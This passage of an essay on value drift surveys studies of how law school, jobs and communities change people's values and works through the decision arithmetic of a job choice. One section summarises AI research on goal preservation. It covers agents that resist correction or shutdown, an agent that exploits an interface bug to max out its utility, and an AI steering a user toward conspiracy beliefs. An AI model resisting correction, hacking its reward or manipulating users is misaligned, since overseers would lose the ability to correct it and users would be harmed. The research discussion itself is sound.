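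A change in one value can also help predict changes in others. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reported, from four longitudinal studies, that when one value becomes more important to a person, its neighbours rise slightly and its opposites fall. On this evidence, an employer who teaches people to care more about status would probably also lead them to care somewhat less about kindness, even without saying anything against it.

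### Law students and economists

Lukeprog's example of value drift was the would-be environmental lawyer who ends up in corporate law, a path researchers have studied. In *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (2004), Kennon Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger followed students through an American law school. The students arrived happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but by the end of the first year their well-being had fallen sharply. They also cared less about community service and more about appearance, and were less motivated by interest in their studies. The declines lasted through the second and third years, and the basic effects recurred among first-year students at another school. Students who had been studying for its own sake got the best grades, but high grades predicted a shift in career preferences away from service and towards lucrative work.

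Sheldon and Krieger measured the same people repeatedly, so the kind of person who chooses law can't explain the change. Ageing also seems a poor explanation, since self-transcendence values rose among the people in their twenties whom Vecchione and colleagues followed. However, the students were not randomly assigned to law school. Misery could also have contributed, because an exhausted student might give less weight to community service for a year without having been taught anything about its worth.

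Krieger and Sheldon (2015), in *What Makes Lawyers Happy?*, later surveyed several thousand practising lawyers in four states. Income, class rank and partnership had little or no association with well-being, while the psychological factors that had declined in law school had the strongest. They surveyed the lawyers only once, so the results can't show that the lawyers' values had changed, or that better values would have made them happier. The results do suggest that law students who gradually come to value money and status more may not be happier as a result.

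*Socialization Effects of Professional School*, by Erlanger and Klegon, followed law students at the University of Wisconsin and found much smaller changes in attitude than critics of legal education had claimed. Yet behaviour can change a great deal. In *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, a later study at the same school, over half the respondents had been interested in public interest law before starting, and 13% took a job in legal aid, as a public defender or in a nonprofit organisation. Among those who had been interested in unconventional jobs, the best predictors of taking one were political orientation and having joined a social action programme during law school. The programme may have protected students' ideals, or those with the firmest ideals may have chosen to join it.

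Bliss, in *Drifting Law Students*, sets out several possible explanations for this gap between intentions and jobs. Law school might teach students to reason without moral commitment. Students might also learn which jobs carry prestige and how few public interest posts exist. Or they might have exaggerated their idealism in the first survey to look like do-gooders. A review in Jotwell credits Bliss with overturning the usual story, which blamed first-year professors for teaching students to give up their commitments and think like hired guns. His subtitle points instead to the "law firm pipeline".

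Money also matters. In a California State Bar study reported by Newman and Copeland (2023), students who drifted away from public interest work had a median law school debt of $140,000, compared with about $100,000 for those who didn't. A graduate who takes a corporate job to repay a loan may be responding to incentives without having changed her values, though some years at the firm might then change them. The effect of early practice is unclear. Evans and Palermo, in *Preparing Australia's Future Lawyers*, followed final-year law students into their first two years of work or further study and found only that workplaces did not uniformly reinforce ethical behaviour.

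Economists have disputed whether studying economics makes people less cooperative. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partners, compared with 39% of other students. The researchers attributed the difference partly to economics training, because other students became more cooperative as they neared graduation and economics students didn't.

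Later researchers have mostly pointed to selection. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Frey and Meier used records from the University of Zurich, which asks students every semester whether they will contribute to two funds for fellow students in need and foreigners. Business economics students gave less than others, but they did so before their training could have affected them. In an Israeli study summarised by Bardi and colleagues, Gandal and colleagues found that economics students cared more about power and achievement than other students did, with no difference between beginners and students finishing their degrees. In *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024), Girardi and colleagues questioned students before and after a microeconomics course, compared them with students taking nutrition, and found no clear effect on selfishness. A single course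 is a mild exposure, so this result doesn't show what ten years in a trading firm would do. But avoiding an economics degree probably does little to protect one's generosity.

### Slow change and sudden change

Erosion is supposed to be dangerous because it is gradual. Gino and Bazerman tried to test this in the laboratory in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants reviewed other people's estimates of how much money a jar held, and the estimators gained by guessing high. Some participants saw the estimates rise gradually over many rounds, while others saw honest estimates followed by a sudden jump. Across four experiments, participants were less likely to object to the gradual rise, partly, it seems, because they failed to notice it.

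The findings warrant caution for two reasons. Harvard Business School concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Even if the results are sound, the experiments measured whether people let someone else's conduct pass during a short session, and those people might have cared about honesty as much at the end as at the beginning.

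The result can be the opposite when people's own conduct is tested. Köbis and colleagues ran four experiments with 725 participants in total (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, 2017). Participants were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when they had the opportunity at once than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. So people may overlook gradual worsening more easily in others, but it may not be how they usually go wrong themselves. Neither set of experiments lasted long enough to show anyone's values changing.

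### Whether people can see it coming

The best-known evidence on how well people foresee changes in themselves comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than others of similar age predicted for the future. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see a performance now by their favourite band from ten years ago.

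The name suggests that people think they have finished changing, but the comparison doesn't quite establish that. Suppose someone knows that her concern for the environment will shift by one point on a scale over the next ten years, and has no idea in which direction. Let D be the shift, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

E(D) = 0, but E(|D|) = 1

A person may expect her values to change over the next ten years without knowing in which direction. If a researcher asks her to fill in a questionnaire as she will then, her best guess is her present score, which looks like a prediction of no change. She remembers the direction of her past changes, so she can report them in full. Memory may also exaggerate how different people used to be. For personality traits, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions with a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart,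 and found that the predicted changes were too small. This reduces the worry about memory, but people may still predict little change because they don't know which way they will change.

The objection is weaker for someone considering a particular job, because they can often guess which way it would change their values. Gwillen could see that colleagues were moving towards Google's values. People in that position who still predict that they won't change can't defend the prediction by saying they don't know the direction.

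Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt studied a related kind of overconfidence in *The Restraint Bias* (2009). People overestimated how well they could control impulses such as hunger and craving, and those who believed they had the most self-control exposed themselves to more temptation. Among people who had recently quit smoking, the more confident spent more time in tempting situations and were more likely to have relapsed four months later. Such relapses are weakness of will in the sense used earlier, since the former smokers presumably still wanted to quit. The study bears on erosion only indirectly, by suggesting that someone who says "I can work there without being affected" may decide to work there because they have misjudged how it will affect them.

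Neither group of researchers tested whether people can predict how a specific employer or circle of friends would change their values, a skill people need to avoid surroundings that would erode those values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments that try to alter values, mentions one reason people might be bad at it. People are generally satisfied with their values and feel no motive to change them, so they may not think to plan for a change.

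### Counting those who leave effective altruism

Effective altruists have tried to measure the value drift they worry about. About five years after joining, one member listed 38 people he had met in his first year who had been involved for at least six months and had taken some concrete step. He sorted them by how large a part altruism played in their lives, using donations of about 50% or about 10% of income as rough labels.

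| Commitment at the start | People | Still at that level after five years |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 16 | 9 |
| About 10% | 22 | 8 |

Nobody moved from the lower group to the higher one. Of the 38 people, 21 (55%) had become less involved. A random sample of this size would leave a plausible range of 40% to 70% for the true rate, but this sample wasn't random, because he left out people he had lost touch with, who were probably more likely to have drifted.

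A second count covered the 17 people who had founded one of the movement's central organisations, most of them student volunteers at the time. About three-quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, about 4% left each year, compared with about 15% in the other group. The founders were unusual from the beginning, and many of their friends and jobs were inside the movement. With only 17 people, one departure changes the result by about six percentage points.

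Marisa, who puts the base rate of drift at about 40–50% over five years, asked her eighteen interviewees about their own chances of drifting. Nine thought they were unlikely to drift, and only two put themselves near the base rate. They may have been overconfident, but they were also more involved than the average effective altruist, and in the first count the more committed people drifted less often (7 of 16, against 14 of 22). Three of the eighteen said they had moved away from the movement's values to some extent, and none had left. Marisa also asked interviewees to refer people who had left, but only two of those referred agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved.

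These counts measure involvement rather than values. Someone who has children, moves to a town without a local group and stops donating counts as a case of drift, even if she plans to start again once the children are in school. The member who made the first count often saw changes after people moved to a new city, joined a new workplace, married or had children. Fifteen of Marisa's interviewees said that losing their connection with the community in some way would make them stop being effective altruists. Losing that connection might weaken a person's concern for strangers, or it might remove the company and encouragement that made it easy to act on that concern. The people who left could help show which explanation is right, but few of them respond.

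### Estimating the risk of a particular job

Someone with a job offer can still do better than guess. Suppose she hopes to work for the public good eventually and is considering a firm where three-quarters of the long-serving staff care mainly about money. It would be a mistake to conclude that she has a 75% chance of ending up like them. She should ask what happened to the people who arrived with aims like hers. With invented numbers for 100 recruits over five years, half of whom arrived with such aims, the answer might be:

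| On arrival | Stayed, with public aims | Stayed, without them | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with public aims | 15 | 15 | 20, aims intact |
| 50 without | 0 | 30 | 20 |

A visitor would see that 45 of the 60 people who stayed, or 75%, lack public aims. But only 15 of the 50 who arrived with such aims, or 30%, lost them. Among those who arrived with them and stayed the full five years, half lost them. The 30% is the better starting estimate of her risk if she could leave as easily as the others did, and the 50% is better if debts or a visa would keep her there.

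Some of that 30% would have lost their aims anywhere. If 10% of similar people lose the same aims over five years in other jobs, the firm accounts for about 20 percentage points. She would also want to know how many of the 15 had really changed and how many were paying off loans. Real firms don't publish such tables, but she would learn more from a few conversations with former employees than from a tour of the office, where she would meet only those who stayed. Gwillen had better evidence than a visitor would, because gwillen had watched the same colleagues change.

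She can then adjust the figure for how she differs from those earlier recruits. The risk is probably higher if she is twenty-two, or if she would also live with colleagues and spend her evenings with them. Close friends elsewhere who share her aims probably lower it. Her own certainty should count for very little. The effective altruist who listed his 38 acquaintances talked to many of those who had drifted, and most of them had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

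## The argument from present values for staying away

Knowing how likely a job is to change one's values does not settle whether to take it. That also depends on how bad the change would be and on what the job offers in return. The simplest argument for staying away measures both by the values the person holds now. Suppose that Ana cares about relieving poverty and has offers from a law firm and a charity. The argument runs:

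1. Ana ranks outcomes by her present values, including outcomes that are years away.
2. Her later self will act on the values it has by then.
3. Working at the firm will probably change her values, and she will then do less of what she now cares about.
4. So joining the firm has a cost by her present values, and she should weigh that cost against the benefits.

Under premise 1, Ana should calculate expected utility using the ranking she has when she chooses. This suits some desires better than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *to what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth, but would press one that removed a desire for heroin. People who want peace want it to come about even if they later stop caring about it, whereas an addict may want heroin only while the craving lasts. Ana's concern for the poor is like the desire for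 peace. If the firm only cured her of wanting cigarettes, she would lose nothing that premise 1 gives her reason to protect.

A naive chooser overlooks premise 2. A resolute chooser could reject it, because she would keep giving after she had lost interest. Few people can count on doing that, and resolve is harder to keep up against a lasting change of values than against a craving, since the later Ana would see no point in it. Premise 3 depends on facts about the firm and requires the change to make a practical difference. It would be false if Ana came to care less about poverty but gave just as much out of habit.

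### What the firm and the charity are worth

At the firm, Ana could give 30 a year for ten years, counting in thousands of dollars of good done by her present values. She puts the chance that her giving would stop after year three at 60%. The charity work would do 20 of good a year for ten years, and for now suppose that it carries no risk to her values. Then:

firm = 0.4 × (10 × 30) + 0.6 × (3 × 30) = 120 + 54 = 174

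charity = 10 × 20 = 200

She should work for the charity. A naive chooser would have compared 300 with 200 and joined the firm.

The answer depends on the size of the risk. If p is the probability that her giving stops after year three, the firm is worth

300 × (1 − p) + 90 × p = 300 − 210p

which equals 200 when p = 100/210, or about 48%. If Ana thought the risk was 40%, the firm would be worth 216 and she should join it, even though she would be accepting a substantial chance of losing something she cares about deeply. That makes avoidance an ordinary decision under risk. Someone who treated any change in her values as taboo would refuse the firm even at a risk of 1%, when it is worth about 298. She would be giving up 98 of good for the poor in order to protect her concern for them.

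Other changes to the example matter just as much. If Ana's interest lasted five years instead of three, the firm would be worth 120 + 0.6 × 150 = 210. If she went on giving 10 a year after the change instead of nothing, it would be worth 120 + 0.6 × (90 + 70) = 216. Either change would make the firm the better choice. People can easily assume that erosion means losing a value completely, and in this example that assumption determines which choice is better.

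Charity workers lose interest too. If Ana has a 10% chance of ceasing to care about her charity work and leaving after year three, the charity job is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 60 = 186, which is still more than the firm job. At 20% it is worth 172, slightly less than the firm job. So she needs to compare the risks of the two jobs, because she can conclude little from the risk at the firm alone.

These sums also leave out Ana's comfort, though her present values may well give some weight to a nicer flat. If she values the firm's higher salary as much as another 30 of good for the poor, the firm's total rises to 204 and she can take the job without inconsistency.

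It will often be hard to tell whether the risk in a real job is above or below 48%. Talking to a few former employees might be enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% risk, but probably not 45% from 50%. In a close case, the calculation is most useful for showing Ana what to find out next, such as whether people who lose interest stop giving altogether.

### Goal preservation in artificial agents

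Writers on artificial intelligence have put the argument in its most general form. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same one. He called this tendency a drive, which *Instrumental succession* explains as a disposition that implies no psychology. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a machine that exists to make paperclips and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and switching would lead to fewer.

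This gives Kennaway part of an answer. Ana judges by her present values because she has no others when she chooses, though they may include a wish to give her later self's values some weight. The argument doesn't show that her present values are better than the ones she would acquire, since the loan shark could use the same argument to justify turning down dinner with kind people.

The argument also doesn't always support keeping one's goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions, especially when other agents' actions depend on an agent's goals. Suppose Ana's aunt, who is good at spotting pretence, will leave 500 to the charity if Ana comes to care more about the family business than about the poor. Judged by her present values, Ana should then try to change them.

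In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when Omohundro's claim holds. In their model, an agent acts on the world in a series of steps. At each step it also chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the same one or any other. A utility function u gives everything that has happened so far, h, a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores of future steps, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later steps count for less.

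Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating a plan. A *realistic* agent at step t judges the whole future by its current utility function and expects its later selves to act on the functions they will then have. It maximises the expected value of

u_t(h_t) + γ × u_t(h_t+1) + γ² × u_t(h_t+2) + …

An *ignorant* agent maximises the same sum but predicts the future as if its present way of choosing would stay in force. A *hedonistic* agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just after that step:

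u_t+1(h_t) + γ × u_t+2(h_t+1) + γ² × u_t+3(h_t+2) + …

| Agent | Utility function used | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Current | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |
| Ignorant | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | Future | Seeks changes that raise its scores | Cares only about surviving to enjoy them |

Their example is a machine that receives rewards for playing chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent does best by typing the command, because it then gets the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), without having to play well again. A realistic agent would leave the function alone, because it would foresee that its later self would otherwise stop trying to win. An ignorant agent sees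 no difference between the two choices, so it might make either.

Among people, the ignorant agent corresponds to the naive chooser and the realistic agent to the sophisticated one. An ignorant Ana would value the firm at 300. A hedonistic Ana's valuation would depend on what she would come to enjoy. Suppose that after the change she would value each year of spending on herself at 40, and the other figures stay the same. She would value the firm at 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × (90 + 280) = 342, and a higher chance of losing her concern for the poor would make the job more attractive to her.

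Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will never change itself in a way that makes its choices worse by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Their model contains no penalty for self-modification, because bad modifications already lead to outcomes with lower utility by the original function. Likewise, premise 1 does not require Ana to value keeping her values for its own sake.

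They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by the original function, since they maximise it. Their results are more informative about what goes wrong when an agent uses a different function or fails to foresee its own changes. Research on the end of history illusion suggests that people may often lack that foresight too. Someone who chooses between two jobs by salary, without noticing that one would change her values, makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent.

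Being realistic also has drawbacks. If the designers gave the machine the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If it is supposed to learn what to value, it may prefer to change itself so that it no longer learns.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how much depends on the values such an agent starts with. They imagine an AI system that can make a man named Bob believe conspiracy theories by showing them to him. If the system serves Bob's initial preferences and he starts out uninterested, it never shows him any. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing them to him forever. A system that serves whatever preferences Bob has at each moment will convert him, given more than two steps, because the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Carroll and colleagues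 add that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. So Ana cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether the firm would corrupt or improve her.

### When the chooser makes small mistakes

The result of Everitt and colleagues assumes an agent that always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices are only nearly the best. Suppose that each choice may fall short by a small amount ε, judged when the agent makes it. Because the agent discounts the future, a change to itself that does its damage much later looks almost free now. After t steps, the loss of future value that such changes cause can be as large as the smaller of

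ε / γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.26 at step 10, 0.74 at step 20 and 2.1 at step 30. By step 45 it reaches 10, the most that can be lost. The formula gives the worst case, and most agents of this kind might do much better.

Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that always pick the option they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such agents lose something from the start, but the possible loss doesn't grow over time, because they never choose to make themselves worse by their own standards, which are nearly correct. For a person, this suggests that being a little wrong about what matters may be less dangerous than repeatedly accepting changes that each seem almost harmless. The comparison is loose, though, because the machine chooses each modification, while a firm can change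 Ana without her choosing anything after the first day.

### Whether dropping a goal is ever irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, 2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro's claim relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it can pursue the goal as well as anyone until the change and no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it.

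They give the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and on Tuesday she no longer had the goal. Similarly, if Ana lost interest in poverty after three years at the firm, she would have given while she valued giving and stopped when she no longer did.

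Southan defended the paper in a LessWrong thread, *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. He agreed that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He disputed only the claim that dropping a goal is irrational.

Most of the critics in the thread replied that the mistake happens earlier, when the agent decides to let the goal go. One of them adapted a case from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day she will lose the goal overnight. She knows this and doesn't press it. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, but she is skipping a step needed to make it blue.

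Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that means-rationality does not forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they won't have when the failure comes. The critic responded that it is irrational to leave out a step one knows to be necessary, and that Marian does this while she still has the goal. Failing to achieve a goal is not in itself irrational, because a person can take every sensible step and still fail through bad luck.

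Another critic, Petr, suspected that the paper was about agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each make ten paperclips now, but one also replaces its goal with making cakes. If the machine counts only this step's paperclips, it is indifferent, but if it counts its lifetime total, it prefers the action that leaves its goal unchanged. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness, writing that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything." An agent could look ahead using its current goal, see that it will no longer have that goal, and regard failing at it then as irrelevant.

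The disagreement seems to depend on the kind of goal involved. Ronya's goal looks like the desire for heroin in the button test. If she wants to have cake only while she still desires it, she loses nothing if the desire is gone on Tuesday, and Southan's verdict on her is plausible, though he conceded in the thread that cake was not the best example. Ana's concern is for poor people, who would still be poor after she stopped caring. If her giving stops after year three, 210 of good goes undone, and she can foresee that possibility when she signs the contract. She values the charity at 200 and the firm at 174, so signing means choosing the option she ranks lower at the time. That choice violates expected-utility theory, whatever she will think in year four.

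So the argument from present values still works, but only for someone who accepts premise 1, and Southan and colleagues are right that premise 1 doesn't follow from means-rationality alone. A person who wanted the poor to be helped only for as long as she cared about them would be unusual, but she wouldn't be making a mistake about means. One of Southan's critics suggested that AI systems will probably have goals they would act to preserve, as Gandhi's opposition to murder would lead him to refuse to become a murderer. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a claim about what such systems will be like, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to cover any rational agent.

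*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-preservation, another of the tendencies that Omohundro expected. It finds that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to resist being switched off needs much stronger premises than the claim that staying on is useful for many goals. Protecting Ana's concern for the poor serves that concern, but she has other concerns too, so she has to compare the two jobs in full to know whether the protection is worth what she would give up for it.

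Another reply is that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, a view of the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's that Andreou (2023) discusses. Someone who means to write a book may put it off every day for ten years, although no single day's delay makes any difference. Marian could be irrational in this way over the two days as a whole. This reply is weaker than the one about the button, because the would-be author still wants to write the book in the tenth year, while Marian stops wanting a blue wall.

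Most people who avoid surroundings that would erode their values can appeal to more than means-rationality. Southan acknowledged in the thread that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become a person who will do it. He also said that abandoning a goal can be a mistake if it makes the person's life go worse. Ana could refuse the firm on either ground even if she accepted everything Southan, Ward and Semler say about timing. She would then have to defend her belief that neglecting the poor is wrong, or that she would be worse off at the firm, and her later self might dispute both.

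## Whether the later self's values should count

The calculation that favors the charity uses only the values Ana has when she chooses. If she took the job at the firm and had lost interest in poverty three years later, she could object that she is the one living this life and that her younger self ignored her values. The strength of that objection depends on whether values a person doesn't have yet can give her reasons now.

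### Ideals and mere preferences

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives Ana grounds for resisting the complaint. He argues against a version of the self-interest theory of rationality on which people should do whatever will best fulfil their desires over their whole lives. On this theory, a person should give the desires she will have in twenty years as much weight as the ones she has today, discounting them only for doubt about whether she will have them.

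He tests the self-interest theory on an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. The young man could treat all of these as tastes and keep a respectable middle age possible, or he could decide that the later values are worthless and make no provision for them. The self-interest theory requires him to treat them as tastes. Under this theory, he should not sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his middle-aged self, unless signing is favoured when both sets of desires are added up impartially.

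Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational, and compares ideals with beliefs. A person can sincerely say that the earth is round and that she may one day stop believing it, but not that it is round and she doesn't believe it now. Likewise, anyone who thinks that some ideals are better justified than others must give special status to those that seem better justified now. This is true even of someone who expects to grow wiser, because if she can already predict what she will come to think, and believes that it will be better justified, she has in effect changed her mind.

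Ana regards indifference to poverty as a mistake, so on this argument she need not give her later indifference the same weight as her present concern. But the argument applies only when people change their minds about what is worth desiring, and many desires come and go without such a change. From age seven to twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he lost that desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. Ana might similarly come to want a quiet flat and long holidays without deciding that poverty is unimportant. She has no ideal that condemns those wants, so she could give full weight to her later liking for comfort and none to a later view that the poor should look after themselves.

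A sceptic will ask why Ana should trust her present ideals, since judgement isn't known to be at its best at the age when people choose a first job. Parfit sees some force in this objection, but replies that if Ana should defer to her later self because that self is as likely to be right as she is, she should defer just as much to any well-informed stranger who is as likely to be right. That seems correct, and if so, humility doesn't justify giving Ana's later self more say than such a stranger.

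Some philosophers go further than Parfit's argument about ideals and count only current desires, of any kind. Shemmer reports in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that *subjectivists*, who trace a person's reasons to her desires, have disagreed about this. Nagel's counterexample is a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, which he thinks it would be plainly irrational to act on. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that a view based on current desires can still account for prudence, because people have present desires about their own futures. On this view, Ana has reason to provide for her later comfort only because she already cares about it, as most people do.

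### Counting every self

Richard Pettigrew thinks the later self's values should count because that self has to live with the present self's decisions. In Open for Debate, he suggests thinking of a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self has the power to decide and will later pass it on. It must give later selves' values some weight, though perhaps less than its own. Past selves' values may count too, if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open.

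He gives one example against relying only on present values and another against deferring entirely to later ones, which leaves some compromise between the two. In an essay for Oxford University Press, he imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he is eighty. He loves the place now, so on present values alone he would pay a good price for it, though it will probably bore him by then. He then imagines making an unchangeable will that leaves everything to an effective health charity. He has watched many people move from the political left to the right as they aged, and he may do the same, but he abhors those views and isn't willing to let an older self who holds them decide.

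For Ana, the compromise matters only if the firm changes her. Suppose that in this case the later Ana would rate her life at the firm at 250, whereas her present values rate it at 90. If the later self's rating gets weight w, that outcome is worth

(1 − w) × 90 + w × 250 = 90 + 160w

and the firm as a whole is worth

0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × (90 + 160w) = 174 + 96w

The charity is still worth 200, because her values stay the same there and the two selves agree. The firm is the better choice once w exceeds 26/96, or about 0.27, so the later self's values can reverse the decision with less than equal weight. With equal weights, the firm is worth 222.

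All of this assumes that the two selves' numbers measure the same thing. But doubling or halving every number in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. If we halve the later Ana's scale, her preferences stay the same, but her 250 becomes 125 and the firm is worth 174 + 21w. That is below 200 even if she gets all the weight, so the recommendation changes.

Economists have the same trouble comparing the utilities of different people. One proposal, which Pettigrew discusses in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is a zero-one rule that assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But this rule treats someone with only mild preferences as if she cared as much as a zealot. Ana might do better to look for something that matters equally to both selves, such as avoiding a month of toothache, and use it as a common unit. She would still have to judge that it matters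 equally to both, and anyone who disputes comparisons between selves will dispute that one too. Such comparisons are not meaningless, however, since people make rough ones whenever they say that a friend cares more about his garden than he used to.

A further difficulty is that Ana's choice helps to decide who gets a vote. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, saw this in an earlier attempt to combine a person's preferences across a life into one timeless ranking. He could not simply tell people to follow their timeless ranking, because what they do now partly creates it. They have to compare the different sets of preferences they might end up with, and how well each life would satisfy them. A prudent person, in his sense, tries to get what he wants and also tries to make himself want what he gets. (Bricker doesn't claim that it is rational to be prudent.)

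This gives a strange advantage to employers who are good at changing people. If the firm could make Ana rate the same life at 400 instead of 250, the later self would need a weight of only about 0.14 to carry the decision. Nothing about the firm would be better except its power to make her like it. In Pettigrew's book, Aneri is choosing between the police and a conservation job. The conservation job suits her present values, but she expects the police to make her value conformity more, after which police work would suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. A rule that looked only at the fit between job and values would tell her to let the police remake her. (She may also be wrong about the change, since Bardi and colleagues' police trainees showed none.)

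One could try to limit this by giving later selves less weight the further their values are from one's present values. Pettigrew objects in the Oxford University Press essay that he would then never choose anything he expected to change his values much, and would stay in "a small circle of my current values". The objection seems to apply even more strongly to giving later selves no weight at all. Still, a person can have reason to change their values based on their present values alone. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he would like to be a bit less serious and expects that seeing more of his friend Gail would help, so he already has a reason to see her.

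If Giang decides by those values, he can't choose a change that he doesn't yet welcome at all. Pettigrew counts this as a loss because he thinks many other ways of valuing things are as reasonable as his own. Ana may agree with him about music or risk but disagree about poverty. In his book, Pettigrew also argues that people may reasonably give more weight to selves whose outlook is close to their present one, so he doesn't regard every preference for values similar to one's own as parochial.

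Past selves make the collective view harder to accept. Blandine, also from the book, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost the desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Few people would say that her past desire gives her a strong reason to join the band. But Parfit points out that conceding this is damaging, because if Blandine can ignore a desire because it is past, it is unclear why Ana can't ignore one because it isn't present.

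The natural reason to count the later Ana's values is that she will be there to enjoy or regret the result, while the young Blandine won't. This is a good reason to care about Ana's future enjoyment, but a weaker reason to let her future values help determine how much poverty matters.

### Choices too large to calculate

Ana can count her later self's 250 only if she can say now what life at the firm would be worth to her after the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some important choices. According to Pereira's *Transformative Experiences*, an experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it substantially changes a person's core values and is so unlike her earlier experience that she can learn what it is like only by having it. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and starting a career can be another.

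Daoust (2021), in *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, explains why Paul thinks this makes it impossible to calculate which choice is best. On Paul's account, a person chooses rationally by imagining what each outcome would be like for her and ranking the results. Someone thinking about having a child can't imagine what it will be like, and doesn't know what preferences she will judge it by. She could ask people who have children and know her well, but Paul worries that a choice based on their word won't be authentic, because it won't rest on values she has developed and endorsed for herself. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she will become.

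Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem before Paul did, according to Oxford University Press (2021). Her 2006 essay *Big Decisions* compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. Ordinary decisions are middle-sized. Her earlier essay *Opting* contrasts opting, making a big decision that transforms the self, with converting and drifting. A drifter takes one ordinary step after another and may notice only afterwards that her life has changed direction. According to Pereira, Ullmann-Margalit also suggested approaching life-changing choices through small steps that keep people close to who they were. This may suit someone unsure about emigrating, but for Ana such steps are much of the danger.

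In response to critics, Paul agrees that people can rationally refuse to swim with hungry sharks, even though an attack would be transformative too. She says they can tell it is a bad idea without imagining what it would be like. Campbell and Mosquera, whose objection Daoust sets out, ask which choices qualify for this exemption. They imagine a series of unfamiliar lives, each with one more second of intense pain a day than the last. If the exemption begins at the 5,001st life, a person can compare the first life with that one but not with the 5,000th, which is hard to believe.

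In Paul's defence, Daoust suggests that a transformative choice creates a problem only if it might satisfy some of the person's new core preferences and frustrate others, whereas a shark attack could only frustrate them. The firm would still be a hard case by that test, because Ana might come to love the money, or she might come to crave status that the firm never gives her.

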